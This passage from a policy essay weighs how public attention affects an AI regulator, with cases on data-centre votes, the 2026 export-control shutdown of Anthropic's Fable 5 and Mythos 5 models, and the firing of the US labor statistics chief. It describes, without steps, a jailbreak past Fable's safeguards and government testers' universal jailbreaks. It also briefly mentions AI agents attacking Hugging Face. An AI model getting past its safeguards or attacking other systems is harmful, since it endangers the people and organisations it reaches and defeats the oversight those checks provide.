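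Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) notes that more than half of the measures in the 41 places began as citizens' initiatives. The votes therefore took place largely where opponents had already organised, not in a random sample of the country. Capital B also repeats a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the results fit Culpepper's finding that business loses influence as public attention grows.

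National polls show the same dislike, and suggest that part of it is about AI itself. In Puck's poll, 62 per cent opposed a data centre for AI in their community, more than the 57 per cent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Only 53 per cent opposed a data centre for services such as online search and video streaming, although people living nearby would presumably face similar noise and water use. After reading arguments in favour of data centres, 58 per cent still opposed one for AI.

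It is less clear that data centres decided many votes for Congress. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate seat, campaigned heavily against them and called his opponent "the face of data centers". But Democrats did well across the country that day, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) says only that data centres may have been a factor. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

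### How fast attention grew

Opposition to data centres seems to have hardened within about a year. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition was 49 per cent in a poll from early 2026 and 61 per cent that summer. An August poll cited by The New Republic found 75 per cent. Pollsters may have worded these questions differently, so the polls are better evidence that opposition grew than of how fast it grew. Campaigners' behaviour is firmer evidence. In April 2026, Ballotpedia expected at least five local measures on data centres that year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that it had counted at least 50 by 4 November.

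Worry about the technology itself has also grown, but more slowly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 per cent of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 51 per cent said neither, the highest share of any area, while 22 per cent chose the Democrats and 23 per cent the Republicans. This might help a new regulator, since neither side would see it as the other's creation. But it also gives both parties a reason to compete for worried voters, as Labour and the Conservatives did over the Sentencing Council's guideline.

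### A subject, a building and a ruling

These polls measure attention to AI in general and to nearby data centres. An AI regulator would need to know how much attention voters pay to one of its own decisions, which the polls don't measure.

Many people have views on AI, but few consider it their most important issue. People who live next to a data centre know what they might lose, which officials approved it and when they can vote against them. Most rulings by an AI regulator would not affect one local community in particular. A decision about whether a company may release a new model affects people all over the world, and hardly any of them could say in advance whether it would help or hurt them.

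Pollsters can't measure attention to a ruling that nobody has made, so the best guide is what happened to other bodies. Public opinions about sentencing did the Sentencing Council no harm until a politician connected them to one line in one guideline. The petitioners in Wilmington similarly connected a general dislike of data centres to a change in a zoning map. General concern about AI could therefore have no effect on hundreds of rulings and then matter a great deal for one.

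### Would most decisions go unnoticed?

More voters call energy policy very important than say the same of AI, and congressional staff also rank energy higher. Yet few people follow energy regulators' routine work, such as the NRC's licence renewals. If AI is a second-rank issue, an AI regulator's routine decisions, such as guidance on test methods or reporting forms, should attract even less notice.

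How much voters care about an issue is a poor predictor of what happens to the agency in charge of it. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who call various problems "very big". In May 2022, 70 per cent said this of inflation, and the Federal Reserve kept its legal protection through that period. In October 2018, 70 per cent said the same of the affordability of healthcare, eight months after Congress abolished the Medicare payment board. One might even have expected concern about healthcare costs to help the board, since its job was to hold down spending.

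The direction of opinion is probably more useful than its strength. Pew found that 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8 per cent liked such leaders. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development slowed, cites figures showing that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. A politician who attacks a decision for being too permissive would have little to fear from voters who disagree.

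A regulator is therefore in most danger when it approves a model. If the model later caused serious harm, the regulator would be accused of leniency, as the Atomic Energy Commission was. If it refused approval, most voters would support it, and attacks would more likely come from companies or a president, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

That protection might not hold if a refusal took away something people already used. In Puck's poll, 46 per cent of likely voters said they used AI often or sometimes, and about as many expected it to improve their lives as to make them worse. Half of those who used AI at all had used ChatGPT in the past week. Millions of people would notice if a product like that were withdrawn.

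Attention can also jump after a single event. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 per cent of voters rated gun policy extremely important, the same share as for the economy. By October, the share for gun policy had fallen 17 points, according to Gallup (2022). Wiblin thinks AI could follow the same course. He credits much of the support in Congress for acting on AI to two events. One was an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. He expects a worse incident to bring in legislators who know less about AI and leave discussions with "much less of a technocratic vibe".

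He is an advocate, and his forecast is a guess. But the gun example suggests that a regulator could not safely wait for attention to fade. Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, within weeks of the shooting and well before voters' interest dropped.

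## Releasing frontier models: who decided in 2026, and how publicly

Withdrawing a product people already use is likely to anger more people than blocking a new one. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, withdraw its two newest AI models three days after their launch. The United States had no independent AI regulator, so President Trump's officials made the decision in about a day, under an export control law. The episode shows how much attention such a decision attracts and who makes it when there is no insulated agency, but it can't show whether an agency would survive making one.

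### Three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations that defend computer systems. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, which relies largely on anonymous officials, reports that the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. According to the officials, Anthropic took days to name them, and one was a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that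 it had withheld the telecoms company's name. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted to use export controls, but others in the administration thought this too drastic.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak*, a way past Fable's safeguards. Nolan (2026) recounts in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the government acted only against Anthropic's.

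Senior officials met the next day and held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. They wanted him to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he argued that they had misunderstood the problem. Officials then asked Trump to authorise export controls. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

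Anthropic later tried the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. One of them, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, told the Post that Fable had deserved "a speeding ticket" and got "the death penalty". The officials' complaint went beyond the jailbreak, though. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

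### An export without a shipment

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that the chipmaker Nvidia had received such letters about sales to China. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

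Applying the rules to an online service meant stretching them somewhat. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users type requests and get answers, and never receive the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

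Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the law review essay, this reply is weak because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce had also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country.

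Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, long before a court was likely to rule, so officials could try the same method again.

### Lifted by negotiation

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he removed the remaining restrictions on both models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days from the order to 30 June. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) counts 19 days, to 1 July, when users regained access.

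Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, an automated filter that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier stops the technique Amazon found in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. After the first stage, Wingrove and Metz wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

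OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, faced similar pressure but received no order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the government. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". After OpenAI showed senior officials its plan, Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman wrote publicly that he had no objection to safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

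The two cases help separate the government's worries about hacking from its quarrel with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that a system of government approval would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. The pressure on OpenAI suggests that dislike of Anthropic was not the only reason for the government's actions. But Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, perhaps because of the quarrel or simply because Fable was already on sale.

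### Presidential regulation

Legal scholars had described this way of governing before June. Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, argue that presidents increasingly regulate the American economy themselves, using their powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. They consider the result less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rule-making. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, the causes they give include an inactive and polarised Congress and courts that defer to presidents on foreign affairs. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the argument to Anthropic and OpenAI.

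The Bureau of Industry and Security explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Lutnick and Anthropic settled the June restriction in private, so the next company has little to guide it. The policy was also unstable. In May Trump dropped a draft order on frontier AI, and a source told Lawfare, a national-security law publication, that he "just hates regulation". On 2 June he signed an order asking officials to design a voluntary review by August. Ten days later his government imposed a compulsory restriction, which it removed before the end of the month. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the 2 June order gave Commerce only a consultative role in developing the tests.

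Meyer and Sitaraman also worry about the blurry line between foreign and domestic matters, because judges defer more to the government on foreign ones. In this case, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to the product, and American customers lost access too.

However, presidential regulation is fast. A Commerce spokesman boasted that the department had resolved its concerns "in just two weeks", whereas the Atomic Energy Commission's hearing on emergency cooling took a year and a half. A long public procedure would have left Fable on sale in the meantime, even if it had been as dangerous as officials feared. Voters also know who the president is, while few could name a commissioner. Meyer and Sitaraman reply that a president's actions are not automatically democratic, and voters can't judge a decision well without knowing the reasons for it.

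Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals, an agency's rules may also change with the president, which weakens part of their comparison. An agency would normally still have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court, so its advantage in transparency is more secure than its advantage in stability.

An independent AI regulator might not have prevented the June order. Export controls rest on a separate law, so Commerce could have withdrawn a model the regulator had just approved. The regulator would have kept its statute and its leaders but lost control of its most important decision. Only Congress could rule this out, by making the regulator's approval final or limiting the use of export controls on AI services.

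### Bodies that test and do not license

Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, already test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for ways around the models' safeguards. They do this with the developers' cooperation, and neither licenses models.

Both began in November 2023 as AI safety institutes. Neither government needed a new statute to create its institute, and either can rename, redirect or close it without one. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later his department withdrew two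 AI models on national-security grounds. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

The British institute, which is part of the science ministry, had an easier change of government. The Conservatives had appointed its chair, Ian Hogarth, and he stayed on after Labour won in 2024. But in February 2025 Labour replaced "safety" with "security" in its name too, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

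The institutes' work had little effect on 12 June. Anthropic says that AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to The Decoder, the authorities had raised no objection to the planned release. A phone call from a chief executive then had more effect than the testing. AISI's part in the testing also gave Britain no say in whether British users kept the model.

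After the shutdown, CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic wrote in its own announcement that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That wording favours the company, and readers could not tell from it how the researchers had reached their view.

The same dependence on companies can also keep serious findings quiet. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two bodies found *universal* jailbreaks, which get past a system's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, and how the company used them to improve its defences. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report was much narrower, yet it led to a worldwide shutdown. Fable was more capable than earlier models, which may justify some of the difference in response, but the testers had also told engineers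 at Anthropic, while Jassy told the treasury secretary.

A testing body seems to escape blame by leaving the decision to others. The anger in June was directed at the White House, the Commerce Department and Anthropic. But the Office of Technology Assessment also only gave advice, and Congress closed it because so few people would miss it. CAISI has a similar weakness, since the AI companies that value its tests might not fight for it if a president or Congress tried to cut its funding.

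Testing also becomes politically risky once a law attaches consequences to the result. The Atlantic Council proposes that the export-control bureau restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. That would make decisions easier to check, but CAISI's researchers would in effect be deciding whether a company could sell its product. Companies and politicians would have a reason to attack their methods, much as opponents of the Medicare payment board attacked a scheme that began with an actuary's forecast. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can be used against them.

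### Why everyone noticed

News of the shutdown spread within hours. ABC News published *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) about seven hours after the order, and the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong published Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, within eight. Indian, German and Ukrainian outlets also covered the dispute.

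Paying customers were directly affected. Anthropic wrote of "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which seems to describe the potential audience rather than the number who had used Fable in its first three days. But businesses had already built the model into their software, and some of those who lost it were used to being heard. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opened his newsletter by saying that he had had to write it without Fable (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). When a military base closes, the town that loses it can be outvoted by towns that don't lose theirs, but when Anthropic switched off Fable, every customer in every country lost it at once.

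The companies were also famous. Anthropic had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public, and the company that reported the jailbreak had a well-known chief executive. An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of companies like these, and journalists would follow its dealings with each.

Rivalry with China added to the attention. Officials wanted to keep Mythos from companies with suspected Chinese ties, while opponents of the restrictions warned that they would damage America's technological lead. Critics could therefore accuse a regulator of helping China whether it approved or refused a model. This weakens the protection a strict regulator might expect from polls showing that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly.

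Even so, heavy news coverage did not make AI a priority for most voters, according to Puck's poll from the same month. The open letter came from cybersecurity experts, technology executives and investors, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Such people can put pressure on a government without winning many votes, so they are more like the organised groups that closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics than the people who voted against data centres.

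### Secret reasons and a missing product

Officials can withhold their evidence on national security grounds, but they could not hide the effect of the June order. Commerce sent the order in a confidential letter. Customers knew that evening that Fable was no longer available, Anthropic announced the order the same day, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

The company could then argue its case openly, while the government relied heavily on anonymous officials to make its own. Anthropic described the jailbreak, explained why it thought it was minor, and later listed the models that could do the same thing. One official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" and that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Others said that Amodei had been unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". Without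 the government's evidence, outsiders could not settle whether Fable was dangerous, and the argument shifted to who had behaved badly.

Relying on classified evidence would hurt an independent regulator more than it hurts a president, because a regulator's best defence is to show its reasoning. Trump's June order asked the National Security Agency to use classified tests to determine which models need review, so the problem is likely to recur. The Atomic Energy Commission could keep its cooling tests out of sight for months before it had to defend its secrecy. A regulator that withdrew a popular model on secret grounds would have to defend both the withdrawal and the secrecy on the first day.

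Decisions are easier to keep secret before a product reaches the public. When officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, they decided who could use one of the world's most capable models, but this drew little notice until the Post described it after the shutdown. Approving a limited release takes nothing away from anyone, so nobody has much reason to complain. A company that gets approval also has little reason to publicise the government's role, whereas one that is refused can announce the refusal within the hour.

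## Jobs: the dismissal of the US labor statistics chief

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts American jobs and, unlike the officials who took Anthropic's model off the market in June 2026, makes no rulings about companies or workers. Yet President Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer, on 1 August 2025, a few hours after it published weak figures. An AI regulator might have to make decisions that lead to people losing their jobs, which is likely to cause more anger than publishing job figures.

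### How the Bureau counts jobs

The Bureau runs two surveys each month. One asks households who is working or looking for work, and produces the unemployment rate. The other produces the number of jobs gained or lost, which usually makes the headlines. This survey asks 121,000 employers how many people are on their payrolls, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025).

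The first estimate is incomplete because the Bureau collects replies for only nine to 15 days before publishing it, and some employers miss the deadline (Jacobson 2025, *Trump’s baseless ‘manipulated’ data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer*). The Bureau then revises each month's figure twice, one and two months later, as late replies arrive. It also recalculates its *seasonal adjustment*, which removes changes that happen every year, such as schools shedding staff in summer. Once a year it corrects the whole series against the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers must file.

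The figures that cost McEntarfer her job come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025):

| Month in 2025 | Jobs added, earlier estimate | Jobs added, estimate of 1 August | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 144,000 | 19,000 | −125,000 |
| June | 147,000 | 14,000 | −133,000 |
| July | – | 73,000 | – |

The revisions to May and June removed 258,000 jobs and lowered the average gain over the three months from about 121,000 a month to 35,000. The Bureau called them "larger than normal". According to Glassdoor's *July jobs report* (2025), more than two-fifths of the June cut came from state and local education, where the Bureau lowered its estimate of new jobs from 64,000 to 7,500. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) attributed the revisions to seasonal adjustment and a longer-term decline in the share of employers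 who reply to the Bureau's survey.

The Bureau also warns, though few headlines mention it, that a monthly change in employment is statistically significant only if it reaches about 136,000 jobs. The July gain of 73,000 was well below that, so the Bureau wrote that employment had "changed little".

### Fired by social media post

Trump wrote, without offering evidence, that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". McEntarfer learned of her dismissal from a reporter who called for comment, according to The Independent's *Former BLS chair breaks silence on being fired by Trump*. She later described the Bureau as a "quiet and usually obscure little corner" of the government. That description fits the agency better than its jobs figures, which investors and politicians wait for every month.

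SAN's *Trump fires Labor Dept. official after weak jobs report, downward revisions* reports that Trump also complained that the Bureau had overstated job growth by 818,000 before the 2024 election. But the Bureau had published that correction in August 2024, during the campaign, when it embarrassed the Democrats. Stephen Miran, a White House economist, gave Axios a milder reason for the firing, saying the Bureau needed "fresh eyes" to deal with its large revisions. He did not repeat the claim that anyone had rigged them.

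Miran had a reasonable point about the size of the revisions, but a new commissioner cannot make employers reply sooner. The commissioner also does not calculate the figures, as the Friends of BLS, a support group, argued in *Removal of BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, a statement published by the Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics (COPAFS). One of the signatories was William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term. The group explained that the Bureau spreads the work among many people to prevent interference. The American Association for Public Opinion Research called corrections "an inherent and expected part of the measurement process" (AAPOR, 2025).

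The Atomic Energy Commission got into trouble by hiding awkward results, but openness did not protect the Bureau. It published its corrections on a fixed schedule and explained how it made them, and the president still used them as evidence of fraud. Openness did help afterwards, because economists from both parties knew the method and could reject the accusation within hours, but they could not get McEntarfer her job back.

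### A term without protection

The commissioner has a fixed term, but the law does not limit dismissal. Under a provision of the U.S. Code's *Title 29* that dates from 1884, the commissioner serves "for four years, unless sooner removed". The statute lists no qualifying reasons for removal, although the Association of Public Data Users argued that disliking the data "is not a qualifying reason" (APDU (2025)). Government Executive's *The neutrality of the agency has been eliminated* (2025) also notes that the statute neither allows nor forbids removal in any particular circumstances.

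The Bureau's independence therefore rested almost entirely on convention. It belongs to the Labor Department but works without the department's direction, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* explains, and the commissioner is its only political appointee. Vermeule argued that conventions last as long as politicians are punished for breaking them. Here the punishment was weak. Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer publicly supported the dismissal, DW reported, and demands for a congressional investigation came mainly from Democrats, unions and professional groups.

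The convention had more effect on the choice of a successor. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, chief economist at the Heritage Foundation and a critic of the Bureau. Conservative and liberal economists objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination when it sensed that he lacked the votes, according to Smith's *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked at the Bureau since 2015. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, with support from JD Vance, now the vice-president. It confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August by 51 to 47, but in a single vote on dozens of nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of opposition to him.

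Congress could try to limit the president's power to dismiss the Bureau's chief. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling left room for such limits only at agencies without executive power. The Bureau might qualify because it collects data and does not penalize anyone, but no court has decided whether it does. Its position inside an ordinary department would probably weaken the argument.

### The Bureau in late 2026

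The Bureau has continued to publish bad news. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the Bureau released its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The same release showed a loss of 23,000 jobs in July 2026. This time the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, only called the data "quite noisy" (Common Dreams, 2026, *Bessent Shrugs Off Ugly Employment Numbers*). A month later the Bureau revised the loss to a gain of 21,000, which supports his description.

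Blaze News' *Blow expectations out of the water* (2026) recounts that Trump praised the "great jobs number" when the Bureau reported 162,000 new jobs for August. PBS News' *Trump keeps heralding an economic boom* (2026) reports that the figure still ended up frustrating him. He wanted lower interest rates, and share prices fell because investors expected a strong economy to bring more inflation. A statistician can hardly publish a number that suits a president in every way, because bad figures embarrass him and good ones can keep borrowing expensive.

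The latest figures are weak again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, shows a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). The bureau had already raised September's figure from 29,000 to 60,000 (IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026)), and in the December release it cut the figure to 3,000.

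In September 2025, a month after the dismissal, the Bureau's yearly correction showed 911,000 fewer jobs than it had reported. This was its largest downward correction on record, and the White House called the agency broken. The equivalent correction in August 2026 was only 79,000. El Balad's *الاقتصاد الأمريكي أضاف وظائف أقل عن السابق مع استمرار تباطؤ سوق العمل* (2026), an Arabic summary of a *Washington Post* article, gives both figures and reports that economists, including McEntarfer, see no evidence of interference in the data.

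McEntarfer said the Bureau also lost about 20 per cent of its staff between January and September 2025, according to Rural Intelligence's *Trump Fired Her for Releasing Jobs Report He Didn’t Like* (2025). Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts were empty at the start of 2026, and that the Bureau had stopped publishing about 350 price indexes. A government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. These losses are at most partly punishment, because earlier governments of both parties underfunded the Bureau too.

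Pressure on individual statisticians would be harder to detect. An employee at another statistical agency insisted to Government Executive that nobody would alter data, but said the dismissal was "in the back of our minds" during "hundreds of small judgment calls". Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, worries about a plan to remove job protection from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, because the government might count statisticians among them.

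### What AI has done to jobs

Economists disagree about whether AI is already reducing employment. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University updated their study of young workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, such as writing software. Their claim concerns only one age group and some occupations, and the paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

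A gap like this is measured relative to the peers' employment. Suppose both groups started at 100 and the peers grew to 110. A 19 per cent gap would then put employment in the exposed jobs at about 89, and nearly half of the difference would come from the peers' growth. If the peers had stayed at 100, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen to 81.

Wu's study of September 2026 found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. Both this and the Stanford finding could be right, because the Bureau counts people as unemployed only if they have no job and have recently looked for one. A graduate who hoped to write software but works in a café counts as employed, and one who has gone back to university is usually not counted as unemployed. AI could therefore push young people into worse jobs, or delay their careers, without raising unemployment much.

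The economists also have to rule out other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so employers faced higher borrowing costs and the new technology at nearly the same time. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

The Bureau's own figures cannot settle the dispute. Unemployment among graduates was 2.4 per cent in November 2026, down from 2.9 per cent a year earlier, but that series covers only people aged 25 and over, which excludes most of the workers in question. The household survey classifies unemployed people by whether they lost a job, left one, returned to the labour force or are looking for a first job, but not by whether an employer bought software to do the work.

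### Who gets the blame

People usually need to know what they lost and who caused the loss before they can punish anyone. Someone who is never hired rarely learns why. The employer may have used AI, had fewer customers or found a better candidate. Even if AI was the reason, several decisions separate the applicant from the regulator. The regulator let a company release a model, another company built a product with it, and an employer bought the product and advertised fewer jobs. A regulator could approve a model that eventually eliminated 100,000 such openings without any rejected applicant blaming the regulator.

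A ruling about a particular use would be very different. Suppose a regulator allowed a hospital group to use a specific AI system to read X-rays without a radiologist. The radiologists would know about the ruling before it took effect, and they have professional bodies, colleagues in other hospitals and patients who trust them. They could object to a particular document signed by particular officials, as the people of Wilmington objected to four changes on a zoning map.

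This gives a regulator that worries about its survival poor incentives. It would be safer refusing the hospital's system, which might eliminate a few hundred jobs, than refusing a general model that might eliminate far more. Patients would probably never know that the refusal had denied them cheaper or faster scans. The hospital and the system's maker would know, so the regulator would still face opposition, but from companies rather than workers.

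Disputed causes also protect a regulator less reliably than this suggests. The Friends of BLS wrote that Trump wanted "to blame someone for unwelcome economic news", and McEntarfer had not caused the news. If unemployment rose sharply, a politician could blame an AI regulator in the same way, and the regulator would have no figures to disprove the charge. Most voters already think AI is advancing too quickly, so many would readily believe it.

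### Deciding quietly

The Bureau published and revised its figures for decades before a president dismissed a commissioner over them, so a public body can report on jobs in full view for a long time without much harm. But the Bureau was safe only as long as presidents accepted the convention. An AI regulator would also be harder to defend, because its head would have signed the approval, whereas the Bureau's defenders could truthfully say that the commissioner had decided nothing.

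Small decisions, such as how companies must report the use of AI in hiring, might still attract little public attention, but decisions that let an employer replace an identifiable group of workers almost certainly would attract it. A legislature could try to avoid the problem by limiting the regulator to judging whether a system is safe, without considering jobs. Officials could then answer critics by pointing to the law.

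The Atomic Energy Commission gave a similar answer in the dispute over warm water from reactors, but it did the agency little good. The dispute died out only after utilities agreed to build cooling towers. Even with authority over job losses, an AI regulator would have no such remedy to order, because employers often want an AI system so that they can employ fewer people.

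## Designs for an AI regulator, tested against visibility

Lawmakers who kept jobs out of an AI regulator's remit would still have to decide who runs it, who can dismiss its leaders and which decisions those leaders make. By December 2026 Americans had published several detailed designs, but Congress had enacted none. The designs differ most in how they respond to the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that presidents can dismiss the heads of nearly all agencies that enforce the law.

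President Trump is the immediate obstacle to a new AI regulator. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 framework opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI. Some Republicans in Congress are more open to regulation. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws.

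The November elections helped supporters of regulation, but not enough to override a veto. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He suggests using bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill, to fund CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He expects CAISI to become the home of American AI regulation.

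### A commission and a promise

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It would have to publish a report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of opening, perhaps with a second, classified version. Sunstein is undecided on whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

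Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to make it so. As a substitute, the president could publicly agree to dismiss commissioners only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce this agreement.

Such a promise could still have some effect because, as Vermeule argued about conventions, a president who broke it would look bad. But it would bind only the president who made it, and commissioners would know at each election that their protection might soon end. It would also protect an obscure commission least, because a broken promise embarrasses a president only if people hear about it.

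Much of the commission's work, such as collecting company reports, would probably attract little notice, but an emergency order would make the news at once. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should also issue licences. That choice would affect its visibility most, because a commission that issued licences would have to rule on every important new model.

### A department that begins with a pause

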